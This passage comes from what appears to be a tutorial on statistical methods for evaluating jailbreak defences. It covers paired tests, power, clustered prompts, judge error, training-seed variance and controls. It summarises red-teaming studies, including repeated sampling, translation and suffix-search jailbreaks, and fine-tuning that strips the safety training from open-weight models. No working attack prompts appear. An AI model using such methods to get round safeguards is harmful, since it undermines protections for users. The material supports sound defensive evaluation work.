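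The crudest analysis treats the two runs as if they had used two unrelated sets of prompts. It adds up the uncertainty of both rates:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.76}{100}+\frac{0.16\times0.84}{100}}\approx 0.0563 .$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 11.0 points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from −3.0 to 19.0 points. A negative fall means the defence makes matters worse.

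This throws information away. Some prompts are strong enough to work against almost anything and others are hopeless, and both runs share that mixture. A *paired* analysis removes it by looking at the change on each prompt. Score a prompt +1 if the defence stopped the attack, −1 if it let a new one in and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is (13 − 5)/100 = 0.08. The average squared score is 18/100, since 18 prompts changed, so the variance of the scores is 0.18 − 0.08² = 0.1736, and

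$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1736}{100}}\approx 0.0417 .$$

The interval is now 8 ± 8.2 points, from −0.2 to 16.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra test runs. The tester only has to keep the result for each prompt.

The paired interval still relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals of this type are also too narrow in small samples, so the lower limit of −0.2 is probably slightly too high.

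*McNemar's test* asks the same question in a way that allows an exact calculation. It ignores the 82 prompts on which nothing changed. If the defence made no difference, each of the other 18 would have been as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is

$$\frac{1+18+153+816+3060+8568}{2^{18}}=\frac{12{,}616}{262{,}144}\approx 0.048 .$$

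Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a *p*-value of 0.096. This means that a defence with no effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about one time in ten, which is more than the customary limit of one in twenty.

Statisticians disagree about whether the exact version is best. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, regard it as too cautious and favour the "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.064 here. The common large-sample version compares (13 − 5)²/18 = 3.56 with a chi-squared distribution and gives 0.059. *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact version when fewer than 25 prompts changed. All three values are above 0.05, so the three versions lead to the same conclusion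 in this example. The data are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of 16 points, so they don't prove that the defence works or that it has no effect.

The two totals alone would not have been enough to reach that conclusion. Here are three ways in which 24 successes can become 16:

| Attacks stopped | New successes | Paired 95% interval for the fall | McNemar's exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
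| 8 | 0 | 2.7 to 13.3 points | 0.008 |
| 13 | 5 | −0.2 to 16.2 points | 0.096 |
| 20 | 12 | −3.0 to 19.0 points | 0.22 |

The evidence for the defence is strong in the first row. In the last row, whether a prompt beats the defence is almost unrelated to whether it beats the bare model, and the paired interval is as wide as the unpaired one. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "24% to 16%".

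*Breaking the Assumptions* tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the replies. On one model, it cut successful attacks from 56 to 49 out of 100. An unpaired test gave *p* ≈ 0.32, and the paper describes the improvement as not significant. But both runs used the same 100 prompts, and the totals don't show how many outcomes changed in each direction. If SmoothLLM stopped seven attacks and let in none that had previously failed, McNemar's exact *p* would be 0.016. If it stopped 20 and let in 13, the defence could easily have no effect.

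### How many prompts would settle the question?

*Power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result (here, at the 5% level) if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%.

Suppose the true rates really are 24% and 16%. For an unpaired comparison, the number of prompts needed in each arm (with the defence and without it) is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.20\times0.80}+0.842\sqrt{0.24\times0.76+0.16\times0.84}\right)^2}{0.08^2}\approx 392 .$$

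The 0.20 is the average of the two rates. The first term in the bracket keeps the false alarm rate at 5% when there is no difference, and the second gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference when there is one. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

For a paired comparison in which 13% of prompts change in the defence's favour and 5% change against it,

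$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.18}+0.842\sqrt{0.18-0.08^2}\right)^2}{0.08^2}\approx 219 .$$

Miller's formula, which uses a single variance throughout, gives 213. The paired study needs 438 test runs instead of 784. The saving depends on how the prompts change. With the "8 and 0" pattern from the table, about 96 prompts would be enough. With the "20 and 12" pattern, the study would need about 391, so pairing would save nothing. A pilot run is the natural way to find out which pattern to expect.

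With 100 prompts, the paired study has a power of roughly 47% and the unpaired one about 29%, so either would fail more often than not to confirm a defence that truly cuts successful attacks by a third. Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the outcome changes on 18 of 100 prompts, the measured fall must exceed about 8.3 points to be significant, so most studies of this size that confirm a true fall of 8 points will overstate it.

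### Comparing two systems and bounding one

The example was a favourable case because attacks succeeded often. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, calculated the statistical power of eight published safety test suites when attacks rarely succeed. She assumed that one model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, simulated 8,000 pairs of results for each suite, and applied an unpaired one-sided test at the 5% level.

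| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 1%, none of the eight suites reached 80% statistical power. Reaching it would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. With an assumed harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

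Kaur's percentages depend only on the number of prompts in each suite and on harm rates she assumed, so any list of 400 prompts would score 18.7%, regardless of its quality. She acknowledges that published estimates of those rates for leading models are sparse. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

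A paired test doesn't help the comparison much at these rates. On 400 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate is expected to fail four times and the safer one twice. For *p* to drop below 0.05, McNemar's exact test needs the outcomes of at least six prompts to change in the same direction (if none change in the other direction, *p* is 2/64, or 0.031). Even if the safer model avoided all four failures and added none, *p* would be 0.125.

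Kaur distinguishes comparing two models, which means detecting a difference between their harm rates, from the much easier task of showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit. Zero harmful answers to 299 prompts is enough to put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. HarmBench is therefore long enough to show that a model's harm rate is under 1%, provided that the model gives no harmful answers, but it is far too short to show that a defence halves a 1% harm rate.

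Rarer harms are also harder to bound. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of getting through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure. Kaur also expresses this as a shift in the odds between two hypotheses. A clean run on 520 prompts lowers the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only about 1.3. A laboratory worried about very rare but catastrophic answers therefore learns almost nothing from such a run.

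### Prompts that resemble each other

Every calculation so far has treated the prompts as independent, but the prompts in a list of attacks are often related. A tester may take 20 harmful requests and write each in five wordings, or translate each into five languages. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the 100 prompts carry less information than 100 unrelated ones.

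Statisticians call such groups *clusters*, and Miller adapts a correction for them from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the overall average from each prompt's score and adds up the results within each cluster. If $D_c$ is the total for cluster *c*, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2} .$$

When the prompts in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average add up and $D_c$ is far from zero. If the prompts are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel, and the resulting standard error is close to the ordinary one. For a paired comparison, the tester uses the changes (+1, −1 or 0) instead of the scores.

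Miller tried the correction on ordinary benchmarks with models made by Anthropic, his employer. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error became 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would have. The standard error became 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Of the three, MGSM most resembles a list of translated jailbreaks.

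For planning, a rougher formula is handier. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance,

$$1+(m-1)\rho ,$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster. Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, and a list of 520 prompts is worth about 153.

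Suppose that the 100 prompts in the 24-to-16 example were 20 requests in five wordings each, and that the changes had a correlation of 0.1 within a request. The design effect would be 1.4, and the paired interval would widen from [−0.2, 16.2] to [−1.7, 17.7] percentage points. Clustering also affects clean runs. If 50 refusals came from 10 requests in five wordings each, and the model always treated the five alike, the tester would effectively have 10 clean trials, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 5.8%.

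Several replies to one prompt form a cluster too. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 prompts with five sampled replies to each. Four prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of *prompts* that produce such a response. Readers can't calculate the share of *replies* that are harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

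Uncorrected errors of this kind may be widespread. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing from the same year found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and Chandrahas's library offers the same method.

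Neither remedy is reliable with few clusters. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters did well. It is better to avoid clustering when choosing the prompts. With 100 runs, a laboratory learns more about harmful requests in general from 100 different requests than from 20 requests in five wordings each. Using several wordings makes sense if the claim is about wordings.

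### The smallest effect a study can detect

Many small laboratories can't choose their sample size, because their budget or the supply of good prompts determines it. They can instead calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For 100 paired prompts, of which 18 have different outcomes with and without the defence, it is about 12 percentage points. A tester who knows this beforehand, and expects the defence to cut the attack success rate by 8 points, can find more prompts or drop the comparison.

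The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest observed difference that counts as significant. In the same study, an observed fall of 9 points would be significant, but a defence with a *true* effect of 9 points would often produce a smaller observed fall, and the result would not be significant.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) includes a table of such figures. The paper tests whether AI agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications pass on private information that doesn't belong in a message. Its main study had 117 scenarios, divided into three types of failure, and a follow-up had 50. The third column gives the paper's minimum detectable differences at 80% power. The last column gives a recalculation for two independent groups, starting from a leakage rate of 65%, the rate that reproduces the published figures.

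| Part of the study | Scenarios | Published figure | Two independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 117 | 11.7 points | 16 points |
| Vague request leads the agent to share too much | 75 | 14.4 points | 20 points |
| Follow-up in working applications | 50 | 17.2 points | 23 points |
| Information goes to the wrong recipient | 24 | 23.4 points | 30 points |
| Private item sits next to the requested one | 18 | 26.1 points | 32 points |

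The columns differ because the published effect sizes match the formula for comparing one sample with a fixed, known rate. When two agents are compared, both rates are uncertain, so the detectable effect is larger by a factor of √2 on the scale that Goel and Gurevych use. All their agents faced the same scenarios, so a paired calculation would be better than either column, and its result would depend on how often two agents had different outcomes on the same scenario. Their main finding holds under any of these calculations because leakage ranged from 14% for the best agent to 98% for the worst.

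The bottom rows matter most for small studies of defences. With 18 scenarios, only a very large difference would be detectable, so Goel and Gurevych sensibly treat their comparisons within each type as descriptive. JailbreakBench's categories need even more caution because each has only ten requests.

If a model's answers vary, collecting more replies per prompt can also lower the minimum detectable effect, because it reduces the noise from relying on a single reply. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one reply per question to an average over ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further reply helps less, because extra replies don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging also changes the measure to the average chance that one reply is harmful, whereas many jailbreak studies count a request as broken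 if any of several attempts succeeds.

Miller warns against making the model always choose its most likely next word, which is what JailbreakBench did. This removes the variation between replies to the same question, but it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. He recommends it only for studies of that setting.

Very long tests have a minimum detectable effect too. Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for the 36 possible comparisons between the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant. He had only the total scores, so he had to use an unpaired test. A paired test on the results for each question might have separated some of these models.

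## Which errors does a confidence interval over test prompts leave out?

The intervals in the previous section cover one source of error, the choice of prompts. They describe how far a result might move if the tester drew another set of prompts from the same population and kept everything else the same, including the rule for counting a success, the judge, the particular trained model and the system that the tester compares it with. A mistake in any of these can affect every prompt, so adding prompts does not average it out.

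Suppose a flawed procedure overstates a success rate by *b* on average. With *n* prompts and a measured rate *p*, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If *p* is about 50% and *b* is 10 points, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 narrows the 95% interval from ±9.8 points to ±1.0, but reduces the typical error only from 11.2 points to 10.0. Chouldechova and colleagues say that this kind of systematic mismeasurement concerns them more than sampling variation does.

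### 392 attempts against one

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang's method, generation exploitation, scored 0.89, and GCG, the suffix search from JailbreakBench, scored 0.31.

Generation exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects its words. Huang and colleagues took eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to select the most promising answer and gave only that one to the judge. For GCG, they searched for a suffix for 500 steps and then took a single answer. So generation exploitation's 0.89 roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates the chance that one answer does.

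If *K* independent answers each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, which gives the earlier formula for at least one success, $1-(1-p)^K$. With *p* at only 1% and *K* at 392, the formula gives 98%, so a method that worked once in a hundred answers could easily beat GCG's 0.31 if given 392 attempts. A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. With 100 requests, the interval for the 58-point gap is about ±11 points, far from zero. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

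They also reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings allowed more variety. This partly contradicts Huang's claim that some settings make the model more vulnerable.

The two measures can diverge because requests differ in difficulty. Imagine 100 requests, of which 20 always succeed and 80 never do. The average success rate is 20%, and 49 attempts at each request still break only 20 of them. Now suppose 20 requests succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is again 20%, but 49 attempts at each request would break more than 99 of the 100 on average. A defence could move a model from either state to the other without changing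 the success rate at one attempt.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak is therefore a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests. They also sent each request once to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and counted 31% as successes. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, again without a jailbreak, the figure was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

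The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The resampling test also set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 2.0, well above the usual default. Some of the 160 requests are barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. Adding more requests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

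A small laboratory can easily make the same counting mistake when it tests a defence. Suppose it copies the undefended success rate from a paper that allowed ten attempts per request, then tests its own defended system with one attempt per request. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success with or without the defence, the copied rate will be about 65% and the laboratory's own rate about 10%. The useless defence then seems to stop most attacks, and with 100 prompts the difference is highly significant.

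Saved answers make this mistake avoidable. If a tester has *N* answers to an unchanged request and *c* of them succeed, the chance that *k* of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} .$$

Averaging this over requests gives a success rate for every number of attempts *k* up to *N*, so the tester can compare two systems at the same *k*. The formula doesn't work for attacks that use earlier replies to choose the next attempt, because their attempts are not interchangeable. For those, the tester has to run the attack on both systems with the same limit on attempts.

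### How a judge's mistakes change the measured rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A counted success is either a real one that the judge recognised, with probability TPR × $\alpha$, or a failure that it misread, with probability FPR × (1 − $\alpha$). The expected measured rate is the sum:

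$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) .$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it makes different mistakes on each system. The counts below, for 100 replies per system, follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
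| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| **Measured success rate** | **46%** | **60%** |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

With 1,000 prompts per system, the 95% interval for the difference between the systems would run from about 10 to 18 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. Reporting the judge's 80% accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

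A defence can cause this kind of shift because it changes how the model writes, and judges tend to misread unfamiliar styles of refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge counted successes on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the ranking, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

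A judge with the same error rates on both systems still makes a real gain look smaller. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example from the previous section, a defence cut the success rate from 24% to 16%. A judge with the error rates in the System B column, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, would on average measure 44.4% and 39.6%, a fall of 4.8 points instead of 8. To detect the smaller fall with 80% power, an unpaired study would need about 1,660 prompts per arm instead of 392.

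The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues, whose 100 repeated answers to each of 50 unchanged requests came up earlier, scored those answers with three procedures:

| Procedure | Requests with at least one counted success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |

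One author also read the answers and estimated about 42%, using his own informal criteria. The team had not checked any of the three procedures against independent labels. The procedures also choose among the 100 answers in different ways, so part of the gap may come from selection.

The same judge can be strict about one attack and lenient about another, so choosing the strictest judge does not solve the problem. In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The phrase check counted 144 successes in 150 cases, the classifier 94 and the language model 4. Many of the "successes" were empty. In 31 of 50 selected replies, one model had only translated the request back into English. For an attack based on nested fiction, however, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56.

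Repeated attempts also multiply false positives. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. A judge accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for a best-of-50 score.

If the tester knows the two error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} .$$

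For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 50%, as it should. But the tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system from hand-labelled replies, and with few labels the estimates are rough. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 15 of 50 hand-labelled failures as successes. The 95% interval for its FPR then runs from 19% to 44%, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%, however many prompts the judge has scored.

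For 100 prompts and two systems, it is simpler to have people read all 200 replies. At least two people should read each reply, because people disagree too, and they should not know which system produced it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled 1,200 replies independently. Their agreement on what counted as a refusal, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), was 0.65. They settled the disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with the automatic judge's.

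### When a second training run reverses the result

If a defence retrains the model, a lucky or unlucky seed affects every prompt at once.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared judges, give an example in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They study *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and train further. An attacker can remove such a model's safety training by *fine-tuning* it on harmful questions and answers. Their defence, BECON, alters the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning progresses more slowly. They compare it with RepNoise, an older defence with the same aim. Both sets of results give the share of 699 malicious questions to which the attacked model gave an answer that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

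The main open-weight results come from a single seed, to save computing. The team ran both defences with two more seeds in two of the settings where RepNoise had done better. One setting had 20 passes through the harmful data, and the other had a higher *learning rate*, which means larger changes to the model at each step.

| | RepNoise, 20 passes | BECON, 20 passes | RepNoise, higher rate | BECON, higher rate |
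|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| Second seed | 44.4% | 24.6% | 46.2% | 33.1% |
| Third seed | 36.9% | 24.6% | 42.2% | 32.9% |
| Mean | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

With 699 questions, the 95% interval around RepNoise's first score of 15.7% is only about ±2.7 points, but the second seed gave a score almost 29 points higher. RepNoise beat the other defence on the first seed, and an unpaired test over questions from that seed alone would give a probability of less than one in a million for so large a gap between equally good defences. RepNoise then lost on both of the next two seeds.

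The reruns suggest that BECON is more consistent than RepNoise, since BECON's scores stay within about three points of each other in both settings. They don't establish that BECON is better on average. After 20 passes its mean is 6.8 points lower than RepNoise's, but RepNoise's three scores vary so much that the 95% interval for this difference extends more than 30 points either way. At the higher learning rate the means are almost equal.

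The choice of reruns also favours BECON. The paper describes the rerun settings as the two in which RepNoise had the lower score, but its tables contain two more, at 50 passes (43.4% against 50.2%) and at a still higher learning rate (52.4% against 54.8%). The team did not rerun those, or any setting in which BECON had won. If scores vary this much between seeds, some of BECON's wins may have been luck too, but rerunning only its losses can't show that, even though it can correct losses caused by bad luck.

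Seeds do not always matter so much. The same team ran a simplified version of BECON with three seeds on another model, Qwen2-7B, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points. The defence had lowered the share of harmful answers by 11 to 27 points, so the choice of seed could hardly explain the effect. But a tester with one run can't tell whether a defence's results vary between seeds as little as BECON's or as much as RepNoise's.

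*Identically Trained Language Models* looks at the randomness in the whole of training, including *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chang and colleagues started from 25 collections of training text. For each one they took three pretrained models that differed only in their seed, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They drew 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and for each pair of models they calculated how closely the success rates on individual prompts agreed. (A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together perfectly.)

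| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training only | 0.984 |
| Seed of the pretraining | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and training text | 0.779 |

Two models pretrained on the same text thus have different weak points, and changing the text as well makes little further difference. The ordering was the same for all 25 collections. The pretraining seed also affects which *templates*, fixed texts into which an attacker inserts a harmful request, work best. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the seed of the safety training, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

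The correlation of 0.984 is compatible with RepNoise's instability, because a correlation measures how similar the pattern across prompts is and is not affected by the overall level. If one model fails twice as often as another on every prompt, the correlation between them is still 1. For overall success rates, Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation between models to the training text, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training. These shares are imprecise, and the last could be anywhere from 11% to 37%. RepNoise is also a different kind of training from the safety training in the study, and it is followed by an attack that trains the model again. All the models in the study were small, so the largest models may not vary as much.

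Recording the seed does not make a training run repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with its original seed, on their own hardware and software. The new models agreed with the original and with each other on individual prompts barely more than models trained from different seeds did. Tiny differences in how the processors carry out calculations seem to be enough to make the results diverge.

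The randomness of individual answers is less of a problem. Chang and colleagues cite work by Larsen showing that a different sampling seed or temperature can change whether a model refuses. If a request succeeds with probability *p*, two independent answers to it will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32% when *p* is 20%. The ordinary interval for an average over many prompts already includes this noise, because each prompt contributes an independent draw. But the noise makes statements about individual prompts, such as "the defence stopped these 13 attacks", unreliable, because some of those attacks would have failed on a second try even without the defence.

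### Comparing the defence with doing nothing

Testers need to run the same attack with the defence switched off to show that the attack works, and this also shows how much of the protection comes from the defence. With the perplexity filter, Llama-2 and Vicuna resisted GCG at similar rates, on 99 and 97 of 100 requests, but the filter accounted for a net gain of only 2 requests on Llama-2, compared with 77 on Vicuna. Testers can measure a filter's share directly by recording whether the filter or the model stopped each request.

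Attacks also need a control with the same number of attempts. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, a language-model judge found that PAIR, the rephrasing attack, succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna, with up to nine replies per request. Sending each original request once succeeded on 24%. These figures don't show whether the rewriting helped, because nine plain attempts might have done as well. Translation succeeded on 6% of requests to the same model, so a defence that stops it has stopped an attack that was already weaker than the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request both once and as many times as the attack allows.

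Selecting prompts by their past success can make a useless defence seem to work. Suppose each of 100 prompts works half the time on an undefended model. A tester runs them once, keeps the 50 or so that worked, and runs those again with a defence that does nothing. About 25 will succeed, so the defence will seem to have halved the success rate. The rate would fall just as much if the tester reran the selected prompts without the defence. Chang and colleagues avoided this error when they picked the tenth of prompts that most often broke a model. They chose the prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the success rate on the other half.

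On those prompts, a second model from the same pretraining run failed 0.6% less often than the first, and a model from a new pretraining run failed about 7% less often, although neither had an added defence. Prompts found by attacking one model can therefore work less well on another for reasons unrelated to any defence. This matters when a defence retrains the model and the tester re-uses old jailbreaks. As a control, the tester can give the undefended model the same amount of ordinary training and run the same prompts on it.

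Repeating the whole attack on the undefended system also shows how much the number of successes varies by chance. This is especially useful when one search produces a single suffix or template for all the prompts, because a lucky search then helps on every prompt, and the interval over prompts does not include this source of variation. If two searches against the undefended system succeed on 24 and 17 of 100 requests, 16 successes with the defence are weak evidence that it works.

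The BECON paper has good controls for a different scenario, in which a company lets customers fine-tune its model. Nguyen, Le and colleagues compare BECON with ordinary safety training at three points, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 training examples built around school mathematics.

| When the team measured harmful answers | Ordinary safety training | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8% | 0.7% |
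| After fine-tuning on harmless examples only | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| After fine-tuning with 20% harmful examples | 23.9% | 3.7% |

The upper two rows show that BECON did not start out much safer or simply respond better to fine-tuning of any kind, so neither explains the gap in the last row. These results are averages over three seeds, unlike the open-weight results.

A defence may also reduce harmful answers by making the model worse at everything, so the controls should include harmless tasks. In the open-weight experiments, BECON lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 38.9% to 42.5%. General damage is therefore not an obvious explanation for BECON's effect, although the loss on ARC is a drawback.

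### Which repeats to buy first

A laboratory with a few days of computing time can't repeat everything. The best order for its checks depends on how large each unmeasured error could be and how much computing time it takes to measure.

Reading the replies comes first, because it needs no computing and a bad judge can invalidate every other comparison. With 100 prompts, two people can label all the replies from both systems. With thousands, they can label a random sample from each system, including replies that the judge counted as failures, since checking only the successes would not reveal any that the judge missed.

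The tester should next run the attack on the undefended system, with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts as in the defended run, and then repeat the whole attack on it. If the two undefended totals differ by as much as the claimed gain, the tester should find out why before spending money on more prompts.

For a defence that retrains the model, further training runs usually come before further prompts. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, then with *R* runs, each tested on the same *n* questions, the typical error of the average is roughly

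$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Putting in the figures for 20 passes of harmful fine-tuning gives these errors, in percentage points:

| | One run, 699 questions | Three runs, 100 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| BECON | 2.3 | 4.5 |

For RepNoise, three runs with 300 answers in total are better than one run with 699. For BECON, the single run is better because results hardly differ between runs. The calculation is rough because three runs give only a crude estimate of $\sigma$, but it shows why a tester should do a second run before deciding how many prompts to use. Applying RepNoise to a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.6 hours and applying BECON took 5.7, so two extra runs of each would take about 17 hours, plus the time for the attacks.

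Two runs can show that a defence is unstable, but are too few to estimate its average score. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the mean extends 9 standard deviations on either side with two runs, 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five, so the third run narrows it far more than the fifth.

More seeds will not help with every claim. If a laboratory wants to say which jailbreaks a training method stops, the results of Chang and colleagues suggest repeating the work on a different pretrained model, because a new seed for the safety training hardly changes the pattern. A second model would also be the obvious addition when testing the perplexity filter, which needs no training and whose effect varied widely across four models.

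Saving every prompt, reply and verdict takes almost no effort and lets a tester apply a new judge or a smaller attempt limit later without running a model again. Chouldechova and colleagues found that counting and judging problems are often impossible to correct without such detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

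## How should a gain that the statistics do not confirm be worded?

Suppose a laboratory has made all these checks and still gets the result from the invented example, in which successful attacks fall from 24 in 100 to 16 in 100 and the paired 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −0.2 to 16.2 percentage points. This is an *unconfirmed gain*, a measured improvement whose confidence interval includes zero. Several phrases that people commonly use for such a result are inaccurate.

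"The defence improves robustness" presents a result on 100 prompts as a general fact, although the interval includes zero improvement. "The defence cuts successful attacks by a third" has the same fault, but readers are less likely to notice it because the arithmetic is right.

A single measurement has no trend, so it is misleading to write that a result with a *p*-value of 0.096 "shows a trend towards significance". The phrase implies that a few more prompts would bring the *p*-value down to 0.05. But if the defence does nothing, a second set of 100 prompts will on average show no change, and the pooled fall will shrink from 8 points to 4.

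"The defence has no effect" is also wrong, because it understates the evidence for a gain. The measured fall is 8 points, midway between 0 and 16, so the data fit a fall of 16 points about as well as they fit no effect, and they fit a fall of 8 points better than either. Of the 18 prompts whose outcome changed, 13 changed in the defence's favour. That split is about six times as probable if the true rate of favourable changes is 13 in 18 as it is if each change is equally likely to go either way.

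A sound report of the result could read:

> On the same 100 prompts, the attack succeeded 24 times without the defence and 16 times with it, a fall of 8 percentage points (paired 95% interval −0.2 to 16.2). It succeeded on 13 prompts only without the defence and on 5 only with it. These data are compatible with no effect and with a fall of 16 points.

A short abstract can omit the middle sentence, but it needs the interval, because otherwise most readers will remember only the 8.

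A one-sided test, which checks only whether the defence helps, gives *p* = 0.048. This test is legitimate if the laboratory chose it before seeing the data. Switching to it after seeing the two-sided result of *p* = 0.096 doubles the chance of announcing a useless defence as a success.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

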